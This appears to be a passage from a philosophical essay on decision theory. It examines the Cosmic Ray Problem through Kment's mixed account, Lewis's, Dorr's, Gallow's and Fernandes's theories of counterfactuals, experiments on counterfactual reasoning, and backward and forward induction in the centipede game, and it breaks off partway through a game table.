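The caretaker needs to know that fires set off the alarm and that the alarm doesn't start fires. The woman needs similar knowledge about the rays, and she can't get it from her record, which would look the same if a hidden device fired a ray at anyone who touched the $100. So she still needs some evidence when she uses CDT. If she assigns probability c to such a device, the $100 is worth about 100 − 1,000c, and she should leave it once c is above 9.9%. An unbroken run of hospital visits might well raise c above that. In the problem as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, though, she knows what the rays do, so c is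 zero.

### Kment's mixed account

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees that an agent should hold fixed whatever she can't affect, but argues that followers of CDT sometimes fail to do so. He relies on cases from Arif Ahmed, including a bet about the past.

You are certain of determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the universe yesterday settle everything that happens today. You can raise your arm or leave it down. Either way, you are betting on P, the claim that yesterday's state and the laws guarantee that you leave your arm down.

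| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Leave it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and you can't affect the past, so the usual form of CDT favours raising it. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you leave it down, P is true and you win $1. According to Kment, the usual form of CDT goes wrong because it has you imagine winning $10 by raising an arm that the past and the laws guarantee will stay down. Raising it would then require a small breach of the laws, which David Lewis called a miracle. Kment regards imagining such a win as wishful thinking, since you can't control the laws any more than the past.

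He proposes that you hold on to every fact that your decision doesn't affect, and assess each option on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. If the facts settle what you do, the only possible option is the one you actually take. Assuming that an option is possible then amounts to assuming that you take it, so you should evaluate it as EDT does. If the facts leave every option open, the assumption tells you nothing new, and you should follow CDT. When you are unsure which is the case, you take a weighted average:

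Value of A = P(settled | A is possible) × (EDT value of A if settled) + P(open | A is possible) × (CDT value of A if open)

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is 99% reliable and there is an even chance that the million is there. Someone certain that her choice is open values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. Someone certain that the facts settle her choice values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000.

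Kment doesn't discuss the ray, but his formula can be applied to it. Suppose that rays strike one agent in a million and that, if the facts settle the woman's act, her habit is so firm that only a ray could make her take the $100. If she is certain that her choice is open, taking the $100 is worth almost exactly $100, so she takes it. If she is certain that the facts settle her choice, taking it is worth −$900, so she leaves it, as Eve does.

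A woman who is undecided about determinism does not land halfway between these values. Suppose there are a million agents like her whose acts the facts settle, and a million whose choices are open. Taking the $100 is possible for every agent whose choice is open, but for only one of the settled agents, the one whom a ray strikes. So if she assumes that taking the $100 is possible, the odds are a million to one that her choice is open.

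| Her confidence that the facts settle her act | Value of the $100 | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost $100 | $100 |
| 99.9% | about $99 | $100 |
| 99.999% | about $9 | $100 |
| 99.9999% | about −$400 | $1 |
| 100% | −$900 | $1 |

She leaves the $100 only if she thinks the probability that her choice is open is less than about nine in a million. Hardly anyone is that sure of determinism, so in practice the formula nearly always gives the same answer as CDT about the ray.

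The convinced determinist is a difficult case. Kment could defend her by pointing out that, if the facts settle her act and she does take the $100, then a ray really has struck her, because a healthy woman with this habit could take it only if the past or the laws were different. But she is almost certainly healthy. To evaluate the $100, she has to assume that she is the one agent in a million whom a ray has struck, so she never considers what the money would be worth to her if she is healthy, as she probably is.

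What she should do also depends on a fine point of physics. If the past and the laws give her even a one-in-a-million chance of deciding on the $100, her choice is open and she should take it. If they give her no chance, she should leave it. Kment considers a similar jump in the advice for Newcomb's problem and replies that it follows from assessing each option on the assumption that it is possible, since you learn a great deal from that assumption if determinism is true and nothing if your choice is open. This explains the jump, but it is still odd that she should need to know whether her chance of picking the larger banknote is tiny or zero in order to choose between the two.

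James Joyce has defended CDT in a bet like Ahmed's by arguing that if the facts settle what someone will do, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should deliberate as if her choice were open. Following this rule would get the determinist the $100. Kment objects with another bet, in which you are nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1 million if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you deliberate as though determinism were false, you will bet against it to win $1. This is a good reason not to adopt Joyce's rule everywhere, but it has less force against using it for the ray, because neither banknote's payoff depends on whether determinism is true.

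## How the imagined deviation is supposed to come about

An intervention sets an agent's act directly, without specifying what caused it. That is enough for comparing two banknotes. It is less satisfying when somebody asks in the evening how the day would have gone if Appel's agent had turned right, because a right turn needs a cause. The agent in fact went left, so something before the turn must differ in the imagined version. It could be a ray, a stray thought, or a childhood that produced another habit.

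Suppose a woman has a firm habit of going left. She went left this morning, in good health, and no ray came near her. David Lewis, Cian Dorr and Alison Fernandes have each proposed a rule for working out what would have come before an imagined act. None of them wrote about the ray, but we can apply their rules to the sentence "If she had gone right, she would have been hit by a ray."

### Jim, Jack and the quarrel

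In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) borrows a story about two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

The argument that ends with Jack helping is an example of backtracking, which means changing the past to explain how an imagined act came about. Lewis accepts both conclusions, though not in the same conversation. He thinks that counterfactuals are vague, and that when someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners interpret the counterfactual in a way that gives it a chance of being true. They soon return to the usual interpretation. If we then ask whether Jim's pride is doing him any harm, the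 natural answer is no, because Jack would refuse him. Lewis also notices that backtracking sentences sound best with the clumsy phrase "would have to have been".

People may make the same switch with the woman at the fork. When they have just heard how firm her habit is, they may agree that if she had gone right, a ray would have to have hit her. If they are then asked whether her habit protects her from rays, they will probably say no, since she would have been just as safe on the other path.

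On what Lewis calls the standard interpretation, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the act. Otherwise, a match that lay a foot from the striking surface until noon would have to cross that foot in no time to be struck at noon. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period in which the imagined world gradually comes to differ from the actual one. He hopes there is usually no definite answer about how the transition would go, because it could go in several ways. If he is right, the test sentence is already doubtful, since a ray is only one of the things that might make a woman turn right.

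### Nixon and the button

Lewis needed a more exact rule because of an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. In Lewis's general theory, the counterfactual "If A were true, B would be true" is true, roughly, if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. Fine pointed to the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust", which seems true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and some small fault prevents the war is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the theory seems to make the sentence false.

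Lewis replies that we have to discover which similarities matter by looking at the counterfactuals we accept. He supposes that the laws of nature are deterministic, that the button works perfectly and that Nixon never presses it. Then he compares four worlds in which Nixon does press it:

- **One small miracle.** History runs exactly as it actually did until just before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to the actual laws. He presses the button and the war follows.
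- **No miracle.** The actual laws hold throughout. Under deterministic laws, two worlds that differ at any time differ at every time, so this world's past differs from ours all the way back, perhaps by a great deal.
- **Two small miracles.** The neurons fire and Nixon presses the button, but then the signal vanishes in the wire. There is no war, though Nixon's fingerprint stays on the button and the click stays on the tape.
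- **A small miracle and an enormous one.** After the press, countless separate miracles stop the signal, remove the fingerprint, clean the tape and correct Nixon's memory. From then on the world matches ours perfectly.

"Miracle" here means a breach of our laws, not of the laws of the world where it happens. Our ordinary judgement about the button fits the world with one small miracle, so the theory has to count that world as the most similar. Lewis gets this result by ranking what matters:

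1. It matters most to avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of the actual laws.
2. Next, the region of space and time in which the worlds match perfectly should be as large as possible.
3. After that, it matters to avoid even small, local breaches.
4. Approximate similarity matters little or not at all, even in things we care about greatly.

The first point rules out the world with the enormous miracle, and the second rules out the world with no miracle, because its past never exactly matches the actual past. The third rules out stopping the signal in the wire, which takes an extra breach of law and gains only an approximate match.

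The ranking doesn't mention past or future, but Lewis thinks it keeps the past fixed because events leave so many traces. One small miracle is enough to depart from the actual course of history, but returning to it would take a miracle for every trace. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that this fails in many ordinary cases involving processes that physics treats as irreversible. If Elga is right, someone who wants to keep the past fixed may have to write that into the rule. Lewis considers such a rule and finds it works well for everyday cases, but he rejects it as a general theory because it rules out in advance exceptions such as time travel.

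### Is the miracle itself a malfunction?

If Lewis's account of the Nixon case is correct, the woman turns right in the imagined world because a few extra neurons fire in her brain. This looks uncomfortably like the ray, because in both cases she is about to do what she always does, something tiny and extraordinary happens in her head, and she does the other thing.

Even so, the test sentence comes out false. A cosmic ray breaks no laws, but one from beyond the solar system would have to have set out years ago, and those years of difference from the actual world count against it under Lewis's second point. If the ray instead appeared from nowhere an inch from her head, it would avoid that earlier difference, but its appearance would also be a miracle, and it would still have to reach her brain and damage it before she turned. Firing the neurons directly keeps the match with the actual world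 for slightly longer and causes no injury that needs hospital treatment. Using Appel's figures, she would lose the 10 for taking the worse path but not the 1,000 for the ray.

The exception is if a ray really did pass just beside her head this morning. A tiny miracle could then have nudged it into her brain, and that might be no greater a departure than making the neurons fire. In that case, we could fairly say that a ray might have hit her, but still not that one would have.

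Although the miracle isn't a ray, it could be another kind of malfunction, depending on when it happens. If the extra neurons fire while she is still making up her mind, she may decide to go right and then do so. If they fire after she has decided to go left, her body acts against her decision, which is a malfunction. Lewis's ranking favours the later moment, because every additional second of perfect match counts. For a quick act, such as grabbing a banknote, the most similar world may therefore be one in which the agent's hand jerks towards the wrong note. Walking takes longer, and a woman whose foot went the wrong way would correct herself at the next step, so one small miracle can send her down the right-hand path only by changing her mind.

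It is odd that the imagined agent's health depends on how long the act takes. The length of the act would change her expected bill only if the hospital charged for mismatches between act and decision instead of for rays.

Lewis returned to these miracles when he discussed freedom in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument holds that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. We control neither, so we don't control our acts. Lewis imagines that he has just put his hand on his desk, and insists he was able to raise it instead. Yet by his own account, raising it would have required a breach of the laws, and nobody can break the laws of nature.

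Lewis answers that "able to break a law" can mean two things. It can mean that a person could do something that is itself a breach of law, or that causes one, like throwing a stone faster than light. It can also mean that a person could do something such that, if they did it, a breach would have occurred. Lewis claims only the second ability. If he had moved his hand, the breach would have come just before the movement. The movement wouldn't have caused the breach, and if anything the breach would have caused the movement.

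This answers the charge that the woman would need magical powers to turn right. It also fits CDT, because a brain event that comes before the turn isn't an effect of the turn. But it doesn't show that the brain event is harmless, since a seizure would also come before the turn and cause it. The woman could even say, without claiming to summon rays, that she is able to do something such that, if she did it, a ray would have hit her.

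In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis's claim that free action in a deterministic world doesn't require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that his own view of laws doesn't let him rule out that we have this ability, and that he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to fix this. On such an account, what someone is able to do depends on what she would do if, for example, she chose or tried to.

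### Changing the distant past instead

Lewis holds the past fixed and lets the laws differ. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws together determine how often you blinked while reading the last sentence. So if you had blinked once more than you did, at least one of them would have been different. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, thinks the past would have been different and the laws would have been the same.

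This sounds like a drastic change, and Lewis rejected it partly for that reason. He argued that small differences tend to grow, so a world with our laws and a slightly different past could hardly stay close to ours for long. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic physical theories, states that start close together stay close for a while. We can therefore make the imagined world match ours as closely as we like, for as long as we like, by choosing an initial state close enough to the actual one.

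The growth of small differences helps Dorr. For each number on a roulette wheel, there are worlds that stay very close to ours until someone spins the wheel, and in which the ball lands on that number. Dorr says much the same about brains. Any medically possible pattern of neural firing over the next few seconds occurs in some world that obeys our laws and has closely matched ours until now. So for the woman to turn right, no law has to be broken and nothing in her brain has to be repaired. The particles of the early universe need only have been arranged very slightly differently, and nobody would have noticed anything until this morning, when her neurons fired differently and she turned right.

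Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law, L, which is true and deterministic. He is debating with Nancy, who wrongly thinks that L has isolated exceptions. Nobody has given Frank a glass of water. Lewis's view implies, implausibly, that if someone had given him one, L would have had an exception and Frank's whole career would have been devoted to a mistake.

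Dorr makes the case stranger by supposing that Frank has a foolish habit of buying ten lottery tickets every time he leaves the house. Frank follows CDT, is sure of L, accepts Lewis's view of the past, and cares about his career more than anything else at stake. Since he expects to buy the tickets, he thinks that if he didn't, L would have an exception and his career would have been a mistake, so he buys them.

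Suppose that Frank would pay $1 million for his career not to have been a mistake, that the tickets waste $20, and that he is 99.9% confident of buying them. Not buying them then has an expected cost of 0.999 × $1 million, or $999,000, while buying them has an expected cost of 0.001 × $1 million plus $20, or $1,020. In fact, he will buy them whenever he is more than 50.001% confident that he will. Frank therefore needs hardly any habit to buy the tickets, whereas Eve leaves the $100 only if she chooses it fewer than about nine times in a million.

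Frank's belief about himself is self-fulfilling, as Eve's is, even though he follows CDT. Nancy's position is worse. Once Frank has convinced her that L is true, she wishes it weren't, so the act she least expects to perform always looks best to her, and any act loses its appeal as soon as she starts leaning towards it.

Someone could try to defend Lewis by saying that L would still have been a law, but with an exception. Dorr notes that Kment and Marc Lange hold views of this kind. But this would be little comfort to Frank, who spent his career arguing that L is true.

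The argument does depend on Frank's unusual concerns. The woman at the fork cares about paths and rays, not about exceptions to L, so the miracle doesn't affect her payoffs. Dorr's own view has a similar weakness. He imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, guarantee that there will be no glass of water on her lectern during a certain debate. On Dorr's view, putting a glass there would have made her career a mistake. He accepts this because her claim is such a peculiar one to stake a career on. He argues that the laws may well be simple enough for people to care about, while any physical description of a past that settles what happens on a lectern is far too complicated for anyone to think.

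Dorr's view also changes which choice is rational under CDT in Ahmed's bet on the past. If the past would have been slightly different had a follower of CDT raised her arm, she expects to lose the bet by raising it, so she leaves it down.

The ray is harder to place under Dorr's view than under Lewis's, because a ray is microscopic. Tiny changes in the early universe could send a particle toward the woman's head as easily as they could alter the firing of her neurons. Suppose that among the lawful worlds close to ours, a ray makes her turn right in one world in a million, and an ordinary fluctuation in her brain does so in one in a billion. If we counted all these worlds equally, a ray would cause about 99.9% of her right turns, and the test sentence would be very nearly true.

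Dorr doesn't require us to count them in this way, because he thinks the conversation affects which facts we hold fixed. These can include the exact positions of particular atoms if we have been talking about them. He asks whether the United States would have been left without a president if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon. The comet must have been on a different path for weeks or years, so astronomers might have seen it coming and had the city evacuated. But we can also hold fixed what the astronomers saw and where the politicians were. In the woman's case, we know that no ray was on its way to her, and her turning right doesn't require one. If we hold the absence of a ray fixed, the test sentence is false.

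Some people may worry that if the past would have been different, the woman's turn must cause the past. Dorr replies that Lewis faces the same worry about his transition period. Suppose a bomb explodes and a flimsy building collapses. The latest small miracle that would have saved the building might be one that stopped the bomb from exploding. In that case, if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have exploded, even though the collapse didn't cause the explosion.

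### Keeping both the laws and the past

Dmitri Gallow (2023) tries to avoid the choice between miracles and a different past. Schwarz explains and criticises his theory in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. For Gallow, a counterfactual is true if it comes out true in at least one correct causal model when we intervene on the act. Changing the act leaves the laws unbroken in a model that represents only the act and the laws, and leaves the initial state of the universe unchanged in a model that represents only the act and that state. No correct model can represent all three, because the laws and the initial state together rule out the changed act. Gallow therefore says that the laws would have held, and that the initial state would have been the same, but he doesn't let us combine these into a single claim that both would have been so.

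In a model that includes her turn and the ray, changing the turn leaves the ray absent, so the test sentence is false. But this approach leaves a gap in the theory's advice. Schwarz describes one bet that pays $1 if the laws hold and another that pays $1 if the initial state is as it was. Gallow's theory recommends taking both, but it doesn't determine whether to take a single bet that combines them.

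Schwarz also worries about leaving out the run-up to an act, and uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on the valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and there would have been no inquiry into the cars' mysterious disappearance. But an intervention that removes the cars at that moment, and leaves them entering the road a minute before, would produce such a mystery. In a comment on the post, Gallow replies that variables carry presuppositions, and that what we take for granted about a system influences which variables we use to describe it. We would normally assume, then, that cars on the road stay there. The reply seems reasonable, but it relies heavily on our sense of which variables are natural. In the woman's case, we need to know whether her last few steps before the fork already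 led towards the right.

### Going back to when she might have gone either way

Fernandes (2024) makes a very different proposal in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*. In one of her examples, your friend Clare met you at the café as planned. If she hadn't, something would plausibly have gone wrong on the way, and she would soon have sent you a message explaining it. We don't imagine her inexplicably swerving past the café at the last second, as we might have to if we kept the past fixed for as long as possible.

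Fernandes turns this into a rule. We rewind history to a branchpoint, which is a time when the act and its absence both had a reasonable probability. More exactly, it is the latest time at which the two probabilities were as close to 50% as they ever get. We then assume that the act happens and ask how probable the rest is:

P(consequence | act, and history up to the branchpoint)

If the laws are deterministic, "history" here means only its large-scale features, since the exact position of every particle would already settle the act.

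No miracles occur under this rule, and nothing very improbable has to happen to bring the act about. The rule allows backtracking only as far as the branchpoint. Fernandes remarks that we are unlikely to conclude that Clare would never have been your friend if she had missed the appointment.

A firm habit makes the rule hard to apply. At dawn today the probability that the woman would go right was perhaps one in a million, and it was no higher yesterday or last year. To find a time when it was near 50%, we may have to go back to before she had the habit. Suppose that when she was ten she was equally likely to settle on either path, and that since then only a ray could have made her break her habit.

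Suppose there are two million girls like her at that age, and half grow up to go left and half to go right. This morning a ray sends one of the left-goers to the right, while nearly all of the million right-goers go right in perfect health. Only about one right turn in a million involves a ray. So if the woman had gone right this morning, she would almost certainly have had the opposite habit, and would presumably go right tomorrow as well. The test sentence is false because we have imagined her with a different habit, not because we have kept her habit the same and removed the ray.

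Now suppose she was never about equally likely to go either way. Perhaps the right-hand path has always been plainly worse, so any healthy person in her place would have learned to go left. Fernandes allows for acts whose probability was never near 50%, including the limiting case of an act that was always very improbable. The branchpoint is then the latest moment when a right turn was as probable as it ever got, which is shortly before the last chance for a ray to strike. Given everything up to that moment, nearly every right turn involves a ray, so the test sentence is true.

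Two women could therefore be exactly alike this morning, with equally firm habits and the same risk of rays. Yet the test sentence would be true of one and false of the other because of what happened when they were ten. That is hard to accept if the sentence is about this morning.

It also fits badly with Fernandes's view that counterfactuals serve to guide reasoning from evidence in similar cases. Someone who knows the woman's habit and sees her go right should suspect a ray, and knowing how ten-year-olds turn out won't help him. Fernandes does warn that surprising events between the branchpoint and the act can make a counterfactual a poor guide. She also mentions Benedict, who is habitually careless about appointments, so his absence is little evidence of a mishap. A habit that forms after the branchpoint could be treated as a similar complication. But then the rule is least useful for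 people with firm habits, whose deviations are the most informative.

Clare raises the same difficulty if she is reliable enough. Fernandes's calculation assumes a branchpoint at which Clare has about a 50% chance of failing to arrive, and at which a failure would very probably mean a mishap. The mishap must therefore have had a chance of roughly 50% or more. If Clare never misses an appointment, there may have been no such moment this week, and the branchpoint might come before she was so reliable, or before you met her. A lower standard for "reasonable probability" would keep the branchpoint closer to the present, but it would also bring back the ray.

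Fernandes doesn't offer the rule as a guide to what we control. Her example is a person who swats whenever a fly appears in front of him and never otherwise. Suppose he has just swatted one. If he had decided not to swat, there would have been no fly, because the branchpoint lies before the fly arrived. But it would be absurd for him to keep his hand still so that the fly would never have come. Fernandes concludes that no single account of counterfactuals can both guide reasoning from evidence and show what an agent controls. She would use different probabilities to decide what the woman can bring about by turning right.

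The verdicts on the test sentence are as follows:

| Account | What is different before the right turn | "She would have been hit by a ray" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, standard interpretation | A few neurons fire, contrary to the actual laws | False |
| Lewis, backtracking interpretation | Whatever best explains the turn | True |
| Dorr | Tiny details of the past, all the way back | False if we hold fixed that no ray was on its way |
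| Gallow | Neither the laws nor the initial state, taken separately | False |
| Fernandes, habit learned after an even start | Her habit | False |
| Fernandes, right turn always very improbable | A ray strikes | True |

### What people do when they imagine an event otherwise

Psychologists have studied whether people who imagine that an event hadn't happened also imagine that its causes were different. *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (Sloman and Lagnado, 2002) tested whether people treat the imagined change as an intervention, which would leave the causes unchanged.

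In their first experiment, Sloman and Lagnado gave 238 students at the University of Texas either a set of causal statements or a matching set of "if–then" statements. In the causal version, A causes B and C, each of which causes D, and D definitely occurred. The students could work out that A must have occurred too. Sloman and Lagnado then asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. Of those who read the causal version, 79% said yes, so they imagined B not occurring while still believing that its cause had occurred. Only 36% of those who read the "if–then" version said yes.

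The question gave no reason for B's absence, so someone could reasonably infer that A was absent too. Later experiments therefore compared questions that left the reason open with questions in which something outside the system prevented the event. In one, 78 students at Brown University read that component A of a rocketship causes component B to operate. Some supposed that B "were not operating", and the rest that B "were prevented from operating". Both groups then said whether A would still operate.

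| Problem | Kept the cause when the reason was open | Kept the cause when something prevented the event |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract events, longer chain | 74% | 80% |
| Light beam that activates a robot, longer version | 55% | 75% |
| Rocketship | 68% | 89% |

The difference is statistically clear only for the rocketship. The differences in the other two problems, which had about 20 students per group, could easily be due to chance. Still, nearly a third of the rocketship students gave up the cause when the question left the reason open, compared with about a tenth when it mentioned prevention. "If she had gone right" also leaves the reason open, while "If someone had steered her to the right" gives a reason, so listeners have much less justification for bringing in a ray.

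More recently, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied questions that allow backtracking. They taught 47 students at New York University how four hormones in mice influence one another. A hormone usually, but not always, produced its effect. The students then read about particular mice and judged, for example, how likely a mouse would have been to have hormone A if its hormone B "had been observed to be absent instead of present".

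The researchers compared several models with each student's 56 judgements. In most of these models, the imagined world is a compromise between what actually happened and what one would normally expect. Suppose, as in their example, that you cooked bacon, which set off the smoke alarm and made the neighbours complain. With the settings they chose for this example, one leading model gives a 39% chance that you would have been cooking bacon if the alarm had been silent. On an ordinary day, knowing only that the alarm is silent, the chance is 25%. The model lowers the probability that you cooked bacon, but by less than it would if it ignored what actually happened.

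A model that left out what actually happened fitted the students' answers worst. Two of the compromise models did best, and one or the other fitted about 70% of the students most closely, though no model captured the full range of answers. Someone who thought about the woman at the fork in line with a compromise model would take her healthy morning into account and still treat the right turn as some evidence of a ray.

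These findings bear on Lewis's account more directly than on Fernandes's. Lewis chose his ranking to fit the counterfactuals that people accept, so it would count against him if people regularly backtracked without prompting. The rocketship students who gave up the cause are mild evidence that they do. Fernandes says she isn't trying to match intuitions or English usage. She wants a rule that serves a particular purpose well, and a survey can't show that her rule serves it badly.

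The percentages also can't settle how the woman should choose. A student who keeps the cause and a student who gives it up may have understood the question differently, and each may have correctly answered the question as they understood it. To show that one of them is mistaken, a researcher would need a task in which the two ways of imagining lead to different choices and one choice earns less, such as picking between two banknotes under a small risk of rays. The students in these experiments made no choices, and they reasoned about the habits of rockets, robots and mice rather than their own.

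## Whether one unexpected move predicts the next

If the woman at the fork turned right one morning, the chance that she would do it again the next day would depend on what causes such turns. If a ray had made a single nerve misfire and done no lasting harm, another right turn would be as unlikely as before. But if half of all such turns came from injuries that make a person turn right every day, the chance of another would rise from about one in a million to about one half.

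Game theorists have argued about this kind of inference since the 1970s. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It usually assumes that players are rational, meaning that each makes the move she expects to have the best result for her. Rationality, like the habit at the fork, makes some moves nearly certain and others nearly impossible. When a player makes an irrational move, her opponent has to guess what she will do next, and a wrong guess can cost him money.

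### The centipede game

The usual example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns. Each can stop, which ends the game, or pass, which gives the other player a turn. In a version with four moves, the payoffs might be:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
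| Ann stops at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody stops | $64 | $16 |

Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each point where someone has to choose is a node, with a branch for every available move, and the payoffs are at the ends of the branches. They solve the game by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first:

- At move 4, Bob gets $32 by stopping and $16 by passing, so he stops.
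- At move 3, Ann therefore gets $16 by stopping and $8 by passing, so she stops.
- At move 2, Bob therefore gets $8 by stopping and $4 by passing, so he stops.
- At move 1, Ann therefore gets $4 by stopping and $2 by passing, so she stops.

The game ends at once, with $4 for Ann and $1 for Bob, although they could have had $64 and $16.

Bob stops at move 2 because he expects Ann to stop at move 3. But he gets a turn only if Ann passed at move 1, and by the same reasoning she would never have done that. If he passes and she then stops, he gets $4. If she passes again, he can take $32 at move 4. Passing is therefore worth more to him than the $8 he gets by stopping if he thinks the chance of her passing again is above one in seven. So he has to decide what he can infer from her first pass about whether she will pass again.

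### Slips of the hand

The German economist Reinhard Selten gave the best-known reason for Bob to infer nothing. Selten studied equilibria, which are sets of plans, one for each player, where nobody gains by changing only their own plan. He had called an equilibrium perfect if its plans were also sensible in parts of the game that play never reaches. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he conceded that this definition still had some difficulties with those parts, and that he had used the word "perfect" too soon.

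Selten's new definition gives every player a small chance of a tremble at each node, where a tremble is a move other than the one she chose. (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly allowed that a person might choose one act but not perform it.) Play then has some chance of reaching every part of the tree, so a player can work out the best reply to any move, however unlikely. He then shrinks the chance of a tremble towards zero and looks at which plans the players end up with. The ray has a similar role in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

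Selten treats trembles, or accidental moves, at different nodes as independent, so after Ann passes by mistake at move 1, Bob still thinks she is no more likely than anyone else to make a mistake at move 3. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1%. If Bob passes, he has a 99% chance of $4 and a 1% chance of $32, which is worth $4.28 on average, so he takes the $8.

The assumption that each unexpected move is an independent slip becomes hard to believe in a longer game. Suppose a game has a hundred moves and Ann has passed 49 times. If each pass was an independent slip with a probability of 1%, the chance of all 49 was 1 in 10^98, yet Bob must still expect her to stop next time. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that explaining the passes as slips by an otherwise perfectly rational player is logically consistent, but questions whether this plausibly describes real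 people.

### Flaws that last

Rosenthal doubted that players should rely on backward induction, and thought they could reasonably assign some probability to an opponent not following it. The economist Ken Binmore objected in 1987 that bad play in a game like chess usually comes from bad thinking, and that someone who has thought badly once may well do so again.

Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related argument in 1989 about two players who meet a fixed number of times. In each round, each player does better by cheating, though both would do better if both cooperated. Backward induction implies that they should cheat from the start. But the argument works only if the players keep believing in each other's rationality, and one of them can destroy that belief by cooperating in the first round. Her opponent then has to explain her move and may decide that she rewards cooperation, so she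 might have a good reason to cooperate.

How much Bob could learn from one pass depends on how often players slip. Suppose that 1% of players always pass, whatever the payoffs, and that the rest mean to stop but slip 1% of the time. Among 10,000 players in Ann's position, 100 always pass and 99 of the other 9,900 pass by mistake, so about half of the 199 passes come from people who always pass. If players slip only 0.1% of the time, there are about 10 mistaken passes, and people who always pass account for 100 of the 110 passes, or about 91%.

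In general, if a share t of players always pass and the rest slip with probability e, then:

P(always passes | one pass) = t / [t + (1 − t)e]

With t at 1%, this gives:

| Chance of a slip (e) | Chance that Ann always passes, after one pass | Bob's average winnings if he passes | The same, if nobody always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $9.11 | $6.80 |
| 1% | 50% | $18.21 | $4.28 |
| 0.1% | 91% | $29.48 | $4.03 |

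Bob gets $8 by stopping. So if 1% of players always pass, he should pass in all three cases, and if nobody always passes, he should stop in all three.

If ordinary players are more careful, Ann's pass is less likely to be a slip, so we learn more from it. Likewise, we learned more from Eve's $100 when the habit was firmer.

So a deviation's rarity is no reason to treat it as a slip. What matters is whether lasting flaws are rarer than slips, and by how much. If only one player in a million always passed and slips stayed at 1%, Ann's pass would raise the chance that she always passes to just one in 10,000, and Bob should stop. But Bob should pass if at least about one player in 650 always passes. He would have to know a good deal about a stranger to be confident that she comes from a population with fewer such players.

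### Passing on purpose

The calculation assumes that ordinary players always mean to stop at move 1. But if Bob responds to a pass by passing, an ordinary Ann should pass at move 1, because she can then stop at move 3 and collect $16 instead of $4. If every ordinary Ann did this, Bob would learn nothing from a pass. He would still think there was a 1% chance that she always passes, so he would stop. Appel's payment for going right had a similar effect at the fork.

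If we ignore slips and assume that 1% of players in either position always pass, there is a balance between these extremes. When an ordinary Ann passes about 6% of the time, 7% of all Anns pass, and one in seven of those who pass always passes. This makes Bob indifferent between stopping and passing. If Bobs pass one time in seven, an ordinary Ann is indifferent too, because stopping gives her $4 and passing gives her either $2 or $16, which also averages $4. In this balance, Ann's pass raises the chance that she always passes from 1% to about 14%, rather than to one half.

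With a few more people who always pass, Bob learns nothing about Ann when she passes at move 1. Once such people make up more than one in 49 players, or about 2%, enough Bobs pass at move 2, because they always pass or are imitating those who do, that every ordinary Ann does better by passing at move 1. Everyone therefore passes at move 1.

Forward induction is reasoning from an opponent's past move to the plan behind it. A chess player does this when a strong opponent gives up her queen and he looks for the trap. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) points out that a deviation that one player detects may hint at a further deviation he can't observe, because the other player may have deviated deliberately. If Ann passes in the hope that Bob will pass too, she will take her $16 at move 3. Bob would be right to think that she didn't pass by mistake, but wrong to treat her as someone who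 always passes.

### Aumann, Stalnaker and the same theorem

So far, Bob has used guesses about how common various kinds of player are. Many game theorists have instead asked what follows if the players' rationality is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents Robert Aumann's 1995 theorem that, in a wide class of games, common knowledge of rationality implies that play follows backward induction.

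Other writers disagreed. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey by Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, lists papers with apparently contradictory conclusions. Some hold that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, others that it is problematic or inconsistent in games with successive moves, and others that the standard models leave something out.

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann stated his theorem and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker stated another, that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. They were apparently using the same definitions, and both had correct proofs. Both were discussing what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which requires a player to choose rationally at each of her nodes, including those she knows play won't reach.

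A three-move game in Pacuit and Roy's (2012) lecture slides, *Epistemic Game Theory*, shows how both could be right. Ann moves first and third, and Bob moves second.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | $2 | $2 |
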